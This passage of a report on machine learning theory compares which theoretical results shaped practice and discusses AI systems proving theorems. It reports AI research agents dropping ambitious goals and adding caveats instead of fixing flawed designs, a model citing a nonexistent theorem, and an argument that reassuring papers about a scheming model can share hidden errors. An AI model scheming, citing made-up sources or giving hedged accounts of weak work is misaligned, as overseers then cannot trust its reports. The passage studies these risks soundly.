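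The comparison should not reassure anyone about safety, because a company can make a model more capable by trial and error, while the essay argues that alignment must eventually work on the first critical attempt, in conditions nobody could test beforehand. Its example is Newtonian mechanics, which makes very accurate predictions but would fail an engineer sending a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The essay also warns that a real science of AI would probably make AI systems more capable before it made them safe. If so, more influential theory could make the problem worse for a time.

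### Comparing the cases

One way to choose between these explanations is to look for what the results that influenced decisions have in common. The table compares eight results on four features: whether researchers can measure the relevant quantity on real models, whether the result takes few resources to use, whether someone has to make a decision about that quantity, and whether the result holds across architectures.

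| Result | Measurable on real models | Cheap to use | Tied to a decision | Holds across architectures | Furthest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss scaling laws | Yes | Yes | Yes: model size, data, when to test | Mostly | Training and safety-testing decisions |
| μP | Yes | Yes | Yes: learning rate | Partly | Training decisions |
| Law of reward over-optimization | Only with a stand-in for human judges | No | Yes: when to stop training | Unclear | Research |
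| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, among transformers | Research |
| Toy models of superposition | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Interpretability tools |
| Grokking progress measures | Only in toy networks | Only in toy networks | No | No | Research |
| Local learning coefficient | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Research |
| Neural tangent kernel | Partly | No | No | Mostly | Research |

Of the results in this report, only scaling laws and μP could be measured with little compute and informed a decision developers had to make. Induction heads are easy to find in almost any language model, but no developer has to decide how many a model should have. The over-optimization law does concern a decision developers face, but using it properly requires the true reward, which they don't have. Whether a result holds across architectures seems to matter less. The kernel theory covers many architectures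 but failed to predict what useful networks learn. Engineers use μP even though theorists had to extend it separately to deeper networks.

This pattern favors two of the explanations. The first is that researchers use experiments instead of theory unless the experiments are too expensive, and the second is that theory about averages is useful when the decision concerns an average. The complaint that theory relies on unrealistic assumptions holds only in a weaker form, since μP shows that some of these assumptions are harmless. Access, urgency and the field's youth may explain why few results of any kind transfer to practice, but not why scaling laws did when induction heads didn't.

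Eight cases can't prove much. Three of them are tied to a decision, including both that changed one. If the two successes had fallen at random among the eight, the chance that both would be among those three is

(3/8) × (2/7) ≈ 11%.

Trying four features makes a chance match even more likely. "Measurable" and "cheap" also get a plain yes in the same three rows, so the table cannot show which of them matters. Anyone filling it in already knows how each case turned out, which makes it easy to see the expected features in the successes. At least one case outside the table doesn't fit the pattern. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful answers are measurable, fairly cheap, relevant to release decisions and independent of architecture, but no release is publicly known to have depended on them. Companies may use such results privately, which would change the last column.

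### AI systems as theorists

If the main problem is a shortage of theorists, AI may soon solve it. In October 2026 OpenAI gave results on 372 open problems in mathematics, all generated by a model that had been given about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation. djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that on November 20 an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

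AI has also proved results in the theory of machine learning. The theorem about false minima began as a conjecture in 2021, which the researchers set aside without publishing. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT to test it numerically, and the results convinced them that it was true. ChatGPT then suggested counting the false minima in the thin shell, and separate copies of the model wrote the proof and checked it. The paper appeared in November.

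An earlier case concerns the oldest known version of stochastic gradient descent, which Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. At each step, the algorithm picks one equation and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. For example, if it starts at (0, 0) and alternates between the equations x + y = 4 and x = 3, its successive answers are (2, 2), (3, 2), (2.5, 1.5) and (3, 1.5), which approach the solution (3, 1).

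Theorists could prove a good worst-case guarantee for the average of all the answers, but practitioners normally use the last one. In this example, the last answer is 0.5 from the solution and the average is about 0.84 away. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) describes how AI proved a guarantee for the last answer whose error bound shrinks at the same rate as the average's. Both now require ten times as many steps for a tenfold smaller error. The researchers' earlier guarantee for the last answer, which combined a human argument with an AI proof, required about 22 times as many. Neither Gemini nor ChatGPT solved the problem alone at the first attempt. Gemini found a promising connection to another branch of mathematics but cited a theorem that did not exist. The two researchers gave the idea to ChatGPT, which produced a valid proof.

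Both results are progress, but neither obviously changes what a developer would do. The Kaczmarz theorem justifies a practice that engineers already followed, which is what Chan means by retrodiction. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though he expects uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis says that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. Resolution likewise suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models lack the research taste of the best people.

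An experiment from the summer of 2026 supports that judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and would have rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when automated reviewers criticized their work, they added caveats instead of changing the design. They finished with more than half the budget unspent.

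This is a sample of only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and companies have since released stronger models. However, a repeat of one project with a different model and software failed in much the same ways. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is still informative because their agents had a score to improve, while these agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

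*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference is especially dangerous in alignment. Checking a proof is a "crisp" task, because experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Judging what a set of experiments implies about a future system is "fuzzy", and human judgment about it may be systematically wrong. If AI systems that do research were trained on human approval, the errors left would mainly be those that reviewers don't notice. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

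Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that many AI-written papers share. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and that each of ten reassuring papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that there is still a 20% chance the theory is false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The probability is then

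0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

about a hundred times higher, although each paper may be correct on its own assumptions.

Limited evidence suggests that AI proofs resemble one another. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had models prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the proofs in a standard English edition, and the pattern held across different models. The study didn't compare many human proofs with each other, so it doesn't show that AI proofs are more alike than human ones. Using the same lemmas is harmless if the proofs are valid. Shared habits would matter more in fuzzy work, where no proof checker can catch a mistake that several models make.

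Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone. They also argue that safety will require some human oversight, and that a theory people can understand would help them begin to provide it. Resolution hopes theory will make automation safer, because researchers can use both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress. Two of its founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-authored Bowkis and colleagues' warning, so the organization knows the risk it is taking. Proofs filter out mathematical errors well, but they can't show that a theorem's assumptions describe a real model.

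Relying on AI to produce the missing theory is also circular, because developers would need some of that theory before they could trust AI to produce the rest. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI systems for fuzzy research tasks. One is to improve human supervision, for example by breaking a hard judgment into easier parts. The other is to train on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to those they can't. Knowing whether it will carry over requires a way to predict generalization, and they name learning theory as one possible source.

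Bowkis and colleagues suggest starting with questions that people answered after a model's training data ended. Researchers could train the model on various easier tasks and see which kind of training best prepares it for those questions. A theorist could try to predict the ranking in advance. The prediction would be measurable and would help decide which tasks to use in training an AI researcher. However, the test would cover only problems that people had managed to solve.
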